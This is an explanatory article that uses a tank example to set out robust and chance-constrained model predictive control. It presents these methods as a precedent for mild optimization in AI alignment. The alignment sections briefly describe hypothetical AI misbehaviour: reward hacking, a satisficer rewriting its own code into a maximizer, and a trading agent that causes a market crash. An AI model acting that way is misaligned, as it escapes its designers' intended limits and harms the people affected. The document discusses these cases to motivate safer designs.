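# Robust and chance-constrained model predictive control as a precedent for bounded optimization

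## What is model predictive control, and what would mild optimization be?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of running a machine or industrial process by repeatedly planning ahead. A computer uses a mathematical model of the process to work out the best sequence of actions for the next stretch of time. It carries out only the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again. Oil and chemical companies took up the method in the 1970s, and engineers now also use it to make robots walk. Unlike most simpler controllers, MPC includes limits, such as a maximum temperature or the furthest a valve can open, in the planning problem.

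The quality of an MPC plan depends on the model used to make it, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Control engineers have therefore developed more conservative versions of MPC. Robust MPC keeps the process within its limits for every error up to a stated size, and chance-constrained MPC does so with at least a stated probability. Both give up some performance. This tradeoff resembles mild optimization, a proposal in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Under this proposal, a system should pursue its goal without optimizing as hard as it can.

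### The planning loop

At each time step, numbered k, the controller runs through the same cycle, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call the receding-horizon framework:

1. Measure the current state x(k), the numbers that describe the process now.
2. Use the model to predict how the state would change over the next N steps under different sequences of inputs. N is the horizon.
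3. Among the sequences that keep the predicted states and the inputs within their limits, find the one with the lowest total cost.
4. Apply the first input of that sequence.
5. Discard the rest, move on to step k+1 and measure again.

Discarding most of each plan lets the controller respond to feedback, because each new plan starts from the actual state of the process rather than the state the previous plan predicted.

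For a process with linear dynamics, the planning problem at step k looks like this:

```
minimize    ℓ(x(0|k), u(0|k)) + ... + ℓ(x(N-1|k), u(N-1|k)) + V(x(N|k))
over        u(0|k), ..., u(N-1|k)
subject to  x(0|k) = x(k)
            x(i+1|k) = A x(i|k) + B u(i|k)    for i = 0, ..., N-1
            u(i|k) in U                       for i = 0, ..., N-1
            x(i|k) in X                       for i = 1, ..., N-1
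            x(N|k) in X_f
```

Here x is the state and u is the input, which the controller sets. x(i|k) is the state predicted at step k for i steps later, so x(0|k) is the measured state and later values are forecasts. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes how the input changes it. Engineers call this the nominal model because it sets all disturbances and errors to zero. The stage cost ℓ scores each step, and the terminal cost V accounts for everything beyond the horizon. X and U are the sets of permitted states and inputs. In practice ℓ and V are often quadratic, meaning weighted sums of squared deviations from a target. With linear dynamics and linear constraints, this makes the problem convex, so any local optimum a solver finds is also a global one.

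The last line of the problem is needed because the horizon is short. It requires every plan to end in the terminal set X_f, a set of states in which a known simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle at high speed while its controller plans only a short way ahead. By the time the controller brakes, no permitted input can avoid the collision. A suitable terminal set rules out plans that lead to such a state, at least according to the model's predictions.

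Ideally the controller would minimize cost over an unlimited future, but that problem is usually intractable. MPC instead repeatedly solves a problem with a finite horizon. Gammelli and colleagues find that with a well-chosen horizon and terminal cost, the results are often almost as good as the unlimited optimum. The horizon is short to limit computation, and within it the solver looks for the best plan the model allows, so the basic method is not mild optimization.

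### From refineries to robots

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, trace model predictive control to a moving-horizon controller that Propoi described in 1963. They also quote a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that sets out the cycle of measuring, computing and applying only the first portion of the result. Engineers at Shell Oil had a first application running in 1973. In 1976 Richalet and colleagues published the first account of working applications, which included a distillation column, a steam generator at a power plant and a PVC plant. In 1983 Shell's engineers recast the calculation as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the limits appear explicitly.

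Kalman and co-workers had already developed an elegant theory of optimal control in the early 1960s. It did well in aerospace but was little used in chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell list several reasons: the theory mostly left out limits on inputs and outputs, real processes are nonlinear, the models were uncertain, and many plant engineers either did not know the theory or thought it impractical.

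The most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet, so a useful controller has to hold the plant as close to them as it can without crossing. Richalet and colleagues made much the same argument in the 1970s. They pointed out that steadier control earns little by itself but pays off when it lets the operators move their target closer to a limit. They put the benefit for the distillation column at $150,000 a year, from a larger flow of its lighter product. Chemical plants also suited early adopters because they change slowly, so the computers of the time could finish one calculation before the next was due.

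MPC still has its greatest acceptance in refining and chemicals, according to Badgwell and Qin's *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*. It has also spread to food processing, cars and aircraft. Robots can now solve the planning problem tens or hundreds of times a second, and Lee's course text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) has a section on MPC for humanoid walking. Engineers have also put considerable work into fitting MPC onto small, cheap industrial controllers. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that the makers of these controllers tend to put reliability ahead of computing power and memory.

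Model predictive control has spread unevenly. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) finds that PID control still dominates in industrial crystallization, a common step in making drugs. PID is a much simpler rule that reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, without using a model or planning ahead.

### A tank that overflows

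A small example is enough to show what goes wrong when an optimizer trusts its model. Take a tank in a chemical plant, with level x(k) in centimetres, that follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The controller chooses u(k), the net amount it pumps in during the step, anywhere from −3 to 3. The disturbance w(k) covers anything that makes the real change in level differ from the planned one, such as a leaking valve or an unmetered inflow. The controller must choose u(k) before w(k) is known, using only the fact that w(k) lies between −1 and 1. This range is the disturbance set. The level must stay at or below 10. For simplicity, the equation allows levels above 10, which count as overflows. Yield rises with the level, so every centimetre of unused tank reduces the yield.

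This is about the simplest case of a family of systems that control theorists have studied closely. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, write the family as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Dw(k), where w lies in a known bounded set. In the tank, A, B and D all equal 1. They also assume that the disturbances are random, independent of one another and average zero. The tank example does not need these assumptions until we introduce probabilities.

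Suppose the planner ignores w. It uses the nominal model x(i+1|k) = x(i|k) + u(i|k), looks three steps ahead and makes the sum of the predicted levels as large as possible (in the notation above, both ℓ and V are minus the level). From a starting level of 5 the best plan is to pump in 3, then 2, then nothing, for predicted levels of 8, 10 and 10. The planner applies the 3 and measures again. Here is how the next few steps go with some disturbances made up for illustration:

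| Step k | Measured level | Input applied | Predicted next level | Disturbance | Actual next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | +0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | +0.4 | 10.4 (overflow) |
| 2 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 10.0 | −0.6 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10.0 | +0.8 | 10.8 (overflow) |

Once the measured level is within 3 cm of the limit, the planner can reach 10 in a single step, and does so by setting u(k) = 10 − x(k). Substituting this into the real tank's equation gives x(k+1) = 10 + w(k), so the tank overflows by w(k) whenever w(k) is positive. If positive disturbances are as common as negative ones, this happens on about half the steps.

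Replanning does not prevent this, because the measurement that lets the planner correct its error arrives after the overflow has happened. (The planning problem applies the limit only from i = 1 for a related reason. No input can change a level already measured, so if the limit applied to that level too, the planner would have no permitted plan after its first overflow.) A longer horizon or a better solver would not help either, since the plan is already the best one according to the model. That plan puts the predicted level exactly at the limit, and the forecast can be off by as much as 1 cm. Robust MPC handles this by planning against a stricter limit than the real one, which is called constraint tightening.

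### Mild optimization

The alignment proposal starts from a different worry, about very capable AI systems given simple instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early writers, gives an example in *Mild optimization*, an article on the former explanatory website Arbital. Someone asks an AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, rather than going on to fill galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

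Mildness is about how hard a system searches, whatever it is searching for, so giving the system a modest goal does not make it mild. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that extra pink cars earn nothing. The system can still never be quite certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and some further precaution can always raise the chance a little more. Limiting side effects is not enough either. A system that tries as hard as possible to minimize its measured impact on the world will consider strange and extreme plans, and if the measure has a subtle flaw, the search is likely to find a plan that exploits it.

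A *satisficer*, a kind of agent that comes up often in this literature, accepts any option that meets a threshold. The version in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the first such action it finds. In the tank example, with a measured level of 8.5 and a threshold of "predicted level at least 8", the model predicts that every input from −0.5 to 1.5 will meet the threshold without breaking the limit. That range includes 1.5, the input chosen by the planner that overflowed the tank. So a satisficer can hold back, but it doesn't have to. Arbital describes a worse case, in which a satisficer that can rewrite its own code might turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer also meets the threshold. Mild optimization therefore means pursuing a goal without pushing the objective as far as it will go, and without creating something else that does.

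A *quantilizer* samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by estimated value. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The trusted distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. For the tank, it could be 1,000 records of what experienced operators did when the level was 8.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks them by the level the model predicts, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those at random. Its choices are better than the average operator's according to the model, and each is something an operator has done. A quantilizer also has less reason than a satisficer to hand its work to a maximizer, provided that doing so would be very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

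The case for both agents rests on the intuition, spelled out in the DeepMind paper, that reward hacking (scoring well on the stated objective in a way nobody wanted) should take more searching to find than the intended behaviour. An agent that searches less would then tend to find the intended behaviour and miss the hack.

### Why look to control engineering?

Much of the writing on mild optimization is theory. Arbital argues that it mostly has to be, because the learning algorithms at the time could hardly exhibit the failures that matter most, such as an agent building another system that optimizes harder to do its work. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* works out the conditions under which a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, but leaves experiments to determine whether any realistic and important task meets them.

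Control engineers have spent decades optimizing with models they know to be wrong. They often build a model by moving a plant's valves, recording the response and fitting equations to it. Qin and Badgwell warn that such models mostly interpolate between data points and should not be expected to predict accurately outside the range of the tests. The plant also drifts as catalysts age and operating conditions change. Even for a laboratory rig of four connected tanks, *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) notes that any mismatch between plant and model affects the control and can make the process settle away from its target.

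The early industrial controllers already had ways to limit how aggressively they acted. The one that Richalet and colleagues built moved towards its target along a gradual path, which engineers could slow down to make the controller more tolerant of model error. Shell's version penalized large changes to the inputs, with a similar effect. Before switching a controller on, engineers tested it in simulation against deliberately altered models. Little of this amounted to a proof. Of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed around 2000, only Honeywell's tuned itself for model error, by optimizing for the worst mismatch within a range the user entered. Robust and chance-constrained MPC apply the same caution more strictly, through formal guarantees.

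An AI system acting in the open world would face the plant engineer's problem to a greater degree. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and so cannot hold an exact model of it. Such an agent would normally be planning with a wrong model.

The analogy is incomplete, though, because in the tank example the objective and the limit are both correct and only the forecast is off. MIRI motivates quantilizers with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. That agent could have a perfect model of the market and still cause a crash, because its objective is flawed. A margin against forecast error would not obviously help, so applying the engineers' methods to flawed objectives needs a separate argument.

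## How does a robust controller stay within limits when its model is wrong?

Robust MPC assumes that the model's errors stay inside the disturbance set. For the tank, the controller must keep the level at or below 10 for every sequence of disturbances between −1 and 1.

### Planning against the worst disturbance

The most direct method is min-max MPC, which looks for the plan with the best result under the worst disturbance:

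```
minimize over u    the maximum over w of  J(x, u, w)
subject to         every limit holds for every allowed w
```

J is the total cost over the horizon, and u and w now stand for whole sequences. *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) traces the problem back to the 1960s and says that solving it exactly is usually too demanding to be practical.

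In the tank, the worst disturbance for the yield is −1 at every step. It lowers the sum of the levels by the same amount under every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best. The plan is cautious only because of the limit, for which the worst disturbance is +1 at every step.

If the planner fixes its whole sequence of inputs in advance, the disturbances add up, and after i steps the real level can be up to i centimetres above the planned one. The planned level therefore must not exceed 9 cm after one step, 8 cm after two and 5 cm after five. If the level also had to stay at or above 0, no six-step plan would be permitted, because the possible levels after six steps would span 12 cm and the limits would be only 10 cm apart.

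This is much too cautious, because the plan leaves out the controller's future corrections. Unexpected inflow would not go uncorrected for five steps, since the controller measures the level after each one and can pump the excess out. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) work out the difference in the standard textbook *Model Predictive Control*, using the tank's equation and an objective that pulls the state towards zero. They compare a fixed sequence of three inputs with three feedback rules, each of which sets the input according to the state at that step. Between a disturbance of +1 throughout and one of −1 throughout, the final states differ by 6 under the fixed inputs and by 3.4 under the feedback rules. With a longer horizon N, the gap for fixed inputs grows as 2N, while the gap for feedback levels off at about 3.24.

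A better planner would therefore optimize over feedback rules instead of numbers. Scokaert and Mayne (1998), in *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems*, found that this resolves the feasibility difficulties of the earlier min-max methods, in which sometimes no permitted plan exists. But the problem becomes larger, because a rule has to give an input for every possible state and the planner must choose among functions. For linear models with convex costs, the planner only has to check the extreme disturbance sequences, but Kerrigan and Maciejowski point out that their number typically grows exponentially with the horizon. Even the tank, with two extremes per step, has 1,024 such sequences over ten steps and more than a million over twenty.

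### A tube around the plan

Tube MPC avoids most of this work by settling on a simple feedback rule beforehand and optimizing only the plan. Rawlings and colleagues credit the underlying idea to papers that Bertsekas and Rhodes published in 1971. Split the real level x into a planned level z and an error e:

```
x(k) = z(k) + e(k)
z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k)
```

Here v is the planned input. The pump receives the planned input plus a correction that removes half the current error, u(k) = v(k) − 0.5e(k). Put this into the tank's equation and subtract the plan, and what remains is

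```
e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k)
```

The plan cancels out, so the planner's decisions do not affect the size of the error. Starting from zero, the error can reach at most 1 cm after one step, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. It can never pass 2, because halving an error of 2 gives 1 and the disturbance adds at most another 1. The real level therefore always stays within 2 cm of the planned level, and this band around the plan is the tube.

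The planner now needs only stricter limits. Keeping the planned level at or below 8 keeps the real level at or below 10. The correction can change the pump input by up to 0.5 × 2 = 1 in either direction, so the planned input must lie between −2 and 2 instead of −3 and 3. With these limits, the planning problem is as easy to solve as the one that ignored disturbances, and the solver doesn't have to evaluate any disturbance sequences.

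The table below shows this controller starting from a level of 5, under the same four disturbances that made the earlier planner overflow twice. The controller computes each planned level from the previous one and uses measurements only for the correction. Figures are rounded to two decimals.

| Step k | Planned level | Measured level | Error | Input applied | Disturbance | Actual next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
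| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | +0.5 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.4 | 8.65 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 8.65 | 0.65 | −0.33 | −0.6 | 7.73 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 7.73 | −0.28 | 0.14 | +0.8 | 8.66 |

The level stays well below 10 unless a long run of disturbances close to +1 brings it near the limit, and even then it could not exceed the limit. The drawback is that the tank is usually less full than it could have been.

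The choice to remove half the error was arbitrary. If the controller removes all of it, with u = v − e, the error equation becomes e(k+1) = w(k). The error then never exceeds 1, and the planned level can go up to 9. No correction could do better, since each disturbance acts before the controller can measure it. On the tank, the stronger correction needs no more pump range than the weaker one, since it is still at most 1 × 1 = 1. In larger systems, a feedback rule that shrinks one error may enlarge another or use up an input the plan needs. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, note that the standard tube methods offer no systematic way of choosing the rule.

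### Tightening step by step

A constant cap of 8 allows for an error of 2 at every step, although the error takes several steps to become that large. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, proposed a scheme that makes use of this. At every step the controller starts a new plan from the measured level, so the error at the start of the plan is zero. Keeping the correction of −0.5e, the limits on the plan then tighten gradually:

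| Steps ahead | Largest possible error | Cap on planned level | Cap on size of planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (already measured) | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 2.125 |
| Many | approaches 2 | approaches 8 | approaches 2 |

With a correction of −e, the caps on the level would be 9 at every step, but the caps on the input would drop from 3 to 2 in a single step. The gentler correction has an advantage here because it leaves more of the pump's range for the early part of the plan.

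The correction never reaches the pump in this scheme, because the controller applies only the first input of each plan, and at that point the error is zero. The plan includes the correction to represent the replanning that will happen later. Planning requires some assumption about how future errors will shrink, and any rule that would actually shrink them works.

The other well-known scheme, which Mayne, Seron and Raković published in 2005, keeps the constant caps but lets the planner choose the level at which its plan starts. The measured level must lie inside the tube around that starting level, which for the tank means within 2 cm of it. The controller then applies the first planned input plus the correction for the gap between the measured and planned levels.

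Zanon and Gros (2021) compared the two schemes in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*. They proved that every plan the constant caps permit has a counterpart that the gradual caps permit, but the reverse is not always true, so the gradual version is less cautious. The two controllers choose the same input in most cases. Zanon and Gros built a simulation to show a difference, in which the controller with gradual caps began with the strongest input available, which the constant caps ruled out.

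Their controllers were steering towards a point in the middle of the permitted region, where the caps matter only occasionally. The tank's objective constantly pushes the level against its cap, so the difference is permanent. With a correction of −0.5e, the constant caps hold the planned level at 8. The gradual caps let each new plan aim for 9 at the next step, and because the controller replans after each step, it keeps aiming for 9. If the disturbances average zero, the gradual caps keep the tank 1 cm fuller on average, with the same guarantee.

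### The general form

For a system with several states the intervals become sets. The model is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), with w in a bounded set W. The correction is a matrix K times the error, so the pump, motor or valve receives u = v + Ke. Two operations on sets do the bookkeeping:

- The Minkowski sum P ⊕ Q contains every point p + q, with p from P and q from Q. It enlarges P by Q.
- The set difference P ⊖ Q contains every point that stays inside P after the addition of any point of Q. It shrinks P by Q.

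```
error dynamics        e(k+1) = (A + BK) e(k) + w(k)
errors after i steps  S(i) = W ⊕ (A+BK)W ⊕ ... ⊕ (A+BK)^(i-1) W
invariant error set   (A+BK)S ⊕ W  is contained in  S
planned states        z in X ⊖ S
planned inputs        v in U ⊖ KS
```

The third line makes S a *robust positively invariant* set, meaning that once the error is in S, it stays there under every allowed disturbance. In the tank, S is the interval from −2 to 2, and an error of 2 is still at most 2 after the next step. X ⊖ S is every level up to 8, and U ⊖ KS is the range from −2 to 2. The gradual scheme uses S(i) in place of S for the plan i steps ahead. K must make A + BK stable, so that errors shrink toward zero when there are no new disturbances. Otherwise the sets S(i) may grow without bound, as they do in the tank when K is zero.

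The smallest invariant set is the infinite sum of the terms in the second line. It is difficult to compute, and Rawlings and colleagues call computing it impossible for many applications in process control. Their shortcut is to choose a number of steps N after which the feedback has shrunk both W and the matching input corrections to at most a fraction α of their original size, then compute the margin for N steps and divide it by 1 − α. For the tank with N = 3, the margin is 1.75 and α is 1/8, so the result is 1.75 ÷ (7/8), or exactly 2.

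The shortcut can badly overstate the margin when N is small. In the textbook's two-state example, where the limits are 1 and the disturbances are at most 0.1, the method first applies at N = 3, but the margins it gives there leave no room for any plan. They leave some room only when N is at least 4.

The feedback can be a correction rule made of several linear pieces instead of a matrix. In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) use an optimization to choose such a rule, aiming to make the tube narrower. They calculate the rule and the tube's cross-section before the controller is switched on, so the problem solved at each step is only slightly larger than in ordinary MPC.

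### Why there is always another plan

Stricter limits keep the next state safe if the planner finds a plan, but by themselves they do not guarantee that it will find one at the following step. Chisci and colleagues observe that constraints and disturbances together can drive a predictive controller into a state from which no permitted plan exists. The design therefore also needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step.

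The proof works by repairing the old plan. In the tank example with gradual caps, suppose the correction is −0.5e and the horizon is three steps. At step k the controller has a permitted plan with levels z1, z2 and z3 and inputs v0, v1 and v2. The levels are at most 9, 8.5 and 8.25, and the inputs are at most 3, 2.5 and 2.25 in size. The plan must also end in the terminal set, which here is all levels up to 8.25. If the planned level is above 8.25, the terminal controller drains it to 8.25, and otherwise it pumps nothing.

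The controller applies v0. The model predicted z1, and the real level turns out to be z1 + w, which is at most 10. Now build a plan for step k+1 from what is left:

1. Use v1 − 0.5w as the first input. The planned level becomes z2 + 0.5w, which is at most 8.5 + 0.5 = 9. The input is at most 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 in size.
2. Use v2 − 0.25w as the second. The planned level becomes z3 + 0.25w, at most 8.25 + 0.25 = 8.5, and the input is at most 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 in size.
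3. The old plan has now run out, so append one step of the terminal controller. It drains at most 0.25, well within the 2.25 allowed, and leaves the planned level at or below 8.25.

Every cap holds, so a permitted plan exists at step k+1. The same argument applies at every later step. The planner does not have to use the repaired plan, and will usually find a better one.

Suppose the tank is at 7 and the planned levels are 9, 8.5 and 8.25. The worst disturbance arrives, and the real level is 10 instead of the planned 9. The repaired plan drains 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, so its levels are again 9, 8.5 and 8.25, exactly on the caps. As each planned step moves one step closer, its cap loosens by just enough to absorb one worst-case disturbance.

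Parsi and colleagues prove the general version in the same way, by shifting the old plan, correcting it for the disturbance that occurred and appending the terminal controller. The assumptions enter at different points:

- A permitted plan must exist at the very first step, or there is nothing to repair.
- The disturbance must lie in W. Every inequality in steps 1 and 2 uses this. A single disturbance of 1.2 could put the level at 10.2.
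- Apart from w, the equation must be right, and the measurement exact. Otherwise the corrections of 0.5w and 0.25w would not have the effects that the proof gives them.
- The terminal controller must work from every state that the shifted plan can end in. Step 3 uses this, and nothing else in the proof could replace it.
- The limits must stay where they are from one step to the next.

The guarantee that the system stays within its limits does not depend on the objective. It also does not require the solver to find the best plan, because any plan that respects the caps is enough. Proofs that the system settles near its target do depend on the cost function.

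### The terminal set as a way to stop

Robust MPC places stricter requirements on the terminal set than ordinary MPC does, because the terminal controller must also handle disturbances. According to Kerrigan and Maciejowski, the early solutions from the 1960s could steer a system into a target set but did not address how to keep it there. Later work solved this by requiring the target set to be robustly invariant and by computing in advance a fixed control law to use inside it.

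Such a set may not exist. Suppose the tank's pump could only add liquid, so that u ran from 0 to 3. Whatever the starting level, a long enough run of +1 disturbances would overflow the tank, so there would be no terminal set and no robust guarantee. A better planner or a wider margin would only delay the overflow. The guarantee depends on the controller being able to offset the disturbance.

Where the set does exist, every plan has to reach it within the horizon, so a smaller set leaves fewer starting states from which the controller can operate. Kerrigan and Maciejowski note that the smallest invariant set is a natural target but can make the range of workable starting states quite small. The largest invariant set allows many more starting states.

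Raković and Mayne show that the terminal controller can be built from two rules designed separately. One keeps the planned state inside its own terminal set, under the tightened limits and with no disturbance. The other keeps the error inside the tube. Added together, the two rules keep the real state inside that terminal set enlarged by the width of the tube.

The controller therefore always has a safe way to finish. After each step, its backup is to follow the rest of its last plan, with corrections, and then switch to a second controller that can run for as long as necessary. The machine can follow this backup if the solver crashes or runs out of time. For a car, the backup might be to brake and stand still in its lane, and for the tank it is to drain to 8.25 and stay there. The planner can choose whichever plan scores best, as long as a backup remains available at every step.

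Some controllers also have a separate fallback. The controller in *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2022) switches to a safe backup policy if the planning problem no longer has a solution.

### When the error depends on the plan

So far the disturbance has come from the same set whatever the controller does, but many model errors depend on what it does. Suppose the tank's pump delivers up to 10% more or less than the controller commands. This adds a disturbance of up to 0.3 in either direction when the pump runs at full power and nothing when it is off. The engineer could widen the disturbance set to run from −1.3 to 1.3. With a correction of −0.5e, the error e could then reach 2.6, and the cap on the planned level would fall to 7.4 even for plans that hardly use the pump.

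Bujarbaruah and colleagues deal with the general case, in which the matrices A and B are uncertain within known bounds. They make the margin part of the optimization, so that it depends on the planned states and inputs, and they calculate the computationally demanding bounds beforehand. In their simulations, the controller ran between 3 and 20 times as fast as an existing tube method for the same kind of uncertainty, and it could start from a set of states about 4% larger.

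For a nonlinear model, the plan generally does not drop out of the error equation as it did for the tank, so the same error may shrink in one region and grow in another. Rawlings and colleagues therefore replace the fixed correction with a second MPC controller, used only to pull the real state back towards the planned path. They tested this on a model of a chemical reactor moving from a stable operating point to an unstable one. Over 100 random disturbance sequences, the tube controller kept the paths closer together during the move than standard MPC did, but was somewhat slower. Finding the right margins is hard for nonlinear systems, and the textbook recommends simulating random disturbances until the limits hold with a probability very close to 1. This is a weaker guarantee, similar to the chance constraints of the next section.

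Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, reduce the tube to a single number, its size s. They assume that some feedback rule, which the engineer need not know explicitly, can pull nearby trajectories together by a factor ρ at each step. The size of the tube then follows

```
s(k+1) = ρ s(k) + w̄(k)
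```

where w̄(k) bounds the new error at that point of the plan. With ρ = 0.5 and w̄ = 1 this is the tank again, and s runs through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The planner computes s along with the plan and tightens each limit in proportion to it. Because w̄ may depend on the planned state and input, a route through a poorly modelled region widens the tube and uses up more of the permitted space. The method also caps w̄ itself, so the controller stays out of regions where the model is too uncertain even when no limit is near. To do this it needs a trustworthy bound on how wrong the model is in each region.

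### Optimizing the feedback as well

Fixing the correction rule in advance made the problem tractable, but it also gave up some flexibility. A planner could choose the feedback together with the plan if it could do so without the explosion of min-max MPC. Optimizing K directly does not work well, because K multiplies errors that themselves depend on K, and the problem stops being convex. The way round this is to write each planned input as a response to past disturbances:

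```
u(i) = v(i) + M(i,0) w(0) + ... + M(i,i-1) w(i-1)
```

The controller can recover each past disturbance by comparing its measurements with the model's predictions. The states are now linear in the gains M, so the solver can optimize the gains and the plan together in one convex problem. For the tank, setting the gain on the latest disturbance to −1 and the others to 0 reproduces the correction of −e. The solver could choose a weaker correction when the pump is needed for other purposes.

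*System level synthesis*, a closely related approach, optimizes the whole response of the controlled system, meaning the maps from disturbances to states and inputs, and then derives a controller that produces that response. Bujarbaruah and colleagues report that earlier methods of this type are less conservative in handling errors in A and B than older ellipsoid-based designs. However, those methods have to search over a grid of extra parameters because they bound products of the uncertainty and the optimization variables.

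Flexibility takes more computing time because the number of gains grows with the square of the horizon. Even the one-state tank needs 45 gains for ten steps and 190 for twenty. Parsi and colleagues therefore optimize the gains once, before the controller starts, choosing them to keep the margins small. In tests on masses connected by springs, their controller solved its planning problem about ten times as fast as the fully flexible version and could start from more states than the standard tube method. But small margins are only a rough proxy for a large set of starting states. In one test, the optimized gains at first did worse than the standard tube, and the researchers had to add a rule that no margin could be larger than the standard tube's.

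## What does a chance constraint promise?

Robust MPC leaves room for the worst sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. An engineer who knows how often each disturbance occurs can accept a small risk of overflow and run the tank fuller. A chance constraint bounds this risk by requiring that a limit hold with at least a stated probability.

Chance constraints come from the mathematics of industrial planning. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out a way to plan over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) showed when a planner can replace such a problem with a convex one with no random quantities. One version of their problem maximizes a probability instead of an expected value, and they used it to study Herbert Simon's notion of satisficing, from which the satisficer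 takes its name.

### The margin as a quantile

Let the tank's disturbance be Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, and independent from step to step. About 1% of disturbances now fall outside the old disturbance set of −1 to 1, so the robust guarantee no longer applies. The correction is still −0.5e, and the real level x is still the planned level z plus the error e. A 95% chance constraint on the real level turns into a limit on the plan:

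```
Pr[ x(k) ≤ 10 ]  ≥  0.95
Pr[ z(k) + e(k) ≤ 10 ]  ≥  0.95
z(k)  ≤  10 − m(k)
```

Here m(k) is the 95% quantile of the error, the smallest number that e(k) stays at or below with probability 95%. The last line is equivalent to the first, and *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) proves this for linear systems in general. The plan does not affect the error, so the engineer can calculate every margin before switching the controller on.

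To find the quantile, the engineer needs the spread of the error. Li, Li and He (2021), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, use a recursion for the variance, which for the tank is

```
var(k+1) = 0.25 var(k) + 0.16
```

The 0.25 is the square of the 0.5 by which the correction shrinks the error, and 0.16 is the variance of a new disturbance. The 95% quantile of a Gaussian lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, which gives these caps:

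| Steps ahead | Standard deviation of error | Margin | Cap on planned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 9.34 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 9.26 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| Many | 0.46 | 0.76 | 9.24 |

The robust tube with the same correction capped the planned level at 8, so accepting a 5% risk makes room for another 1.24 cm.

Most of that gain comes from knowing the shape of the distribution. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, also cover the case where the engineer knows only the mean and variance. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that variance. For the tank, it gives a 95% margin of 2.07 cm and a cap of 7.93 cm, lower than the robust cap. Bounds of this kind can leave no permitted states at all, and *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety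 Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) warns that an overly conservative error bound can do this in its own method.

### One step or the whole run?

The 95% applies to each step separately. A tank whose planned level is 9.24 overflows on 5% of steps, or about 50 times in 1,000. The overflows cluster, and about a quarter of them directly follow another, but 1,000 steps without any is still practically impossible. The planned level is usually at its cap, because the optimal plan tends to use the whole 5% allowance. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020) points out that this happens even when a safer plan exists.

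The practical meaning of 95% also depends on the length of a step. A thousand steps take about 17 minutes if the controller acts every second and about six weeks if it acts every hour.

An operator who wants no overflow at all needs a limit on the risk over the whole run. The simplest way to get one is to use the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so allowing a risk of 1 in 100,000 at each step keeps the risk over 1,000 steps to at most 1%. The matching quantile is 4.26 standard deviations, or 1.97 cm, so the cap drops to 8.03 cm and nearly all of the extra room is gone.

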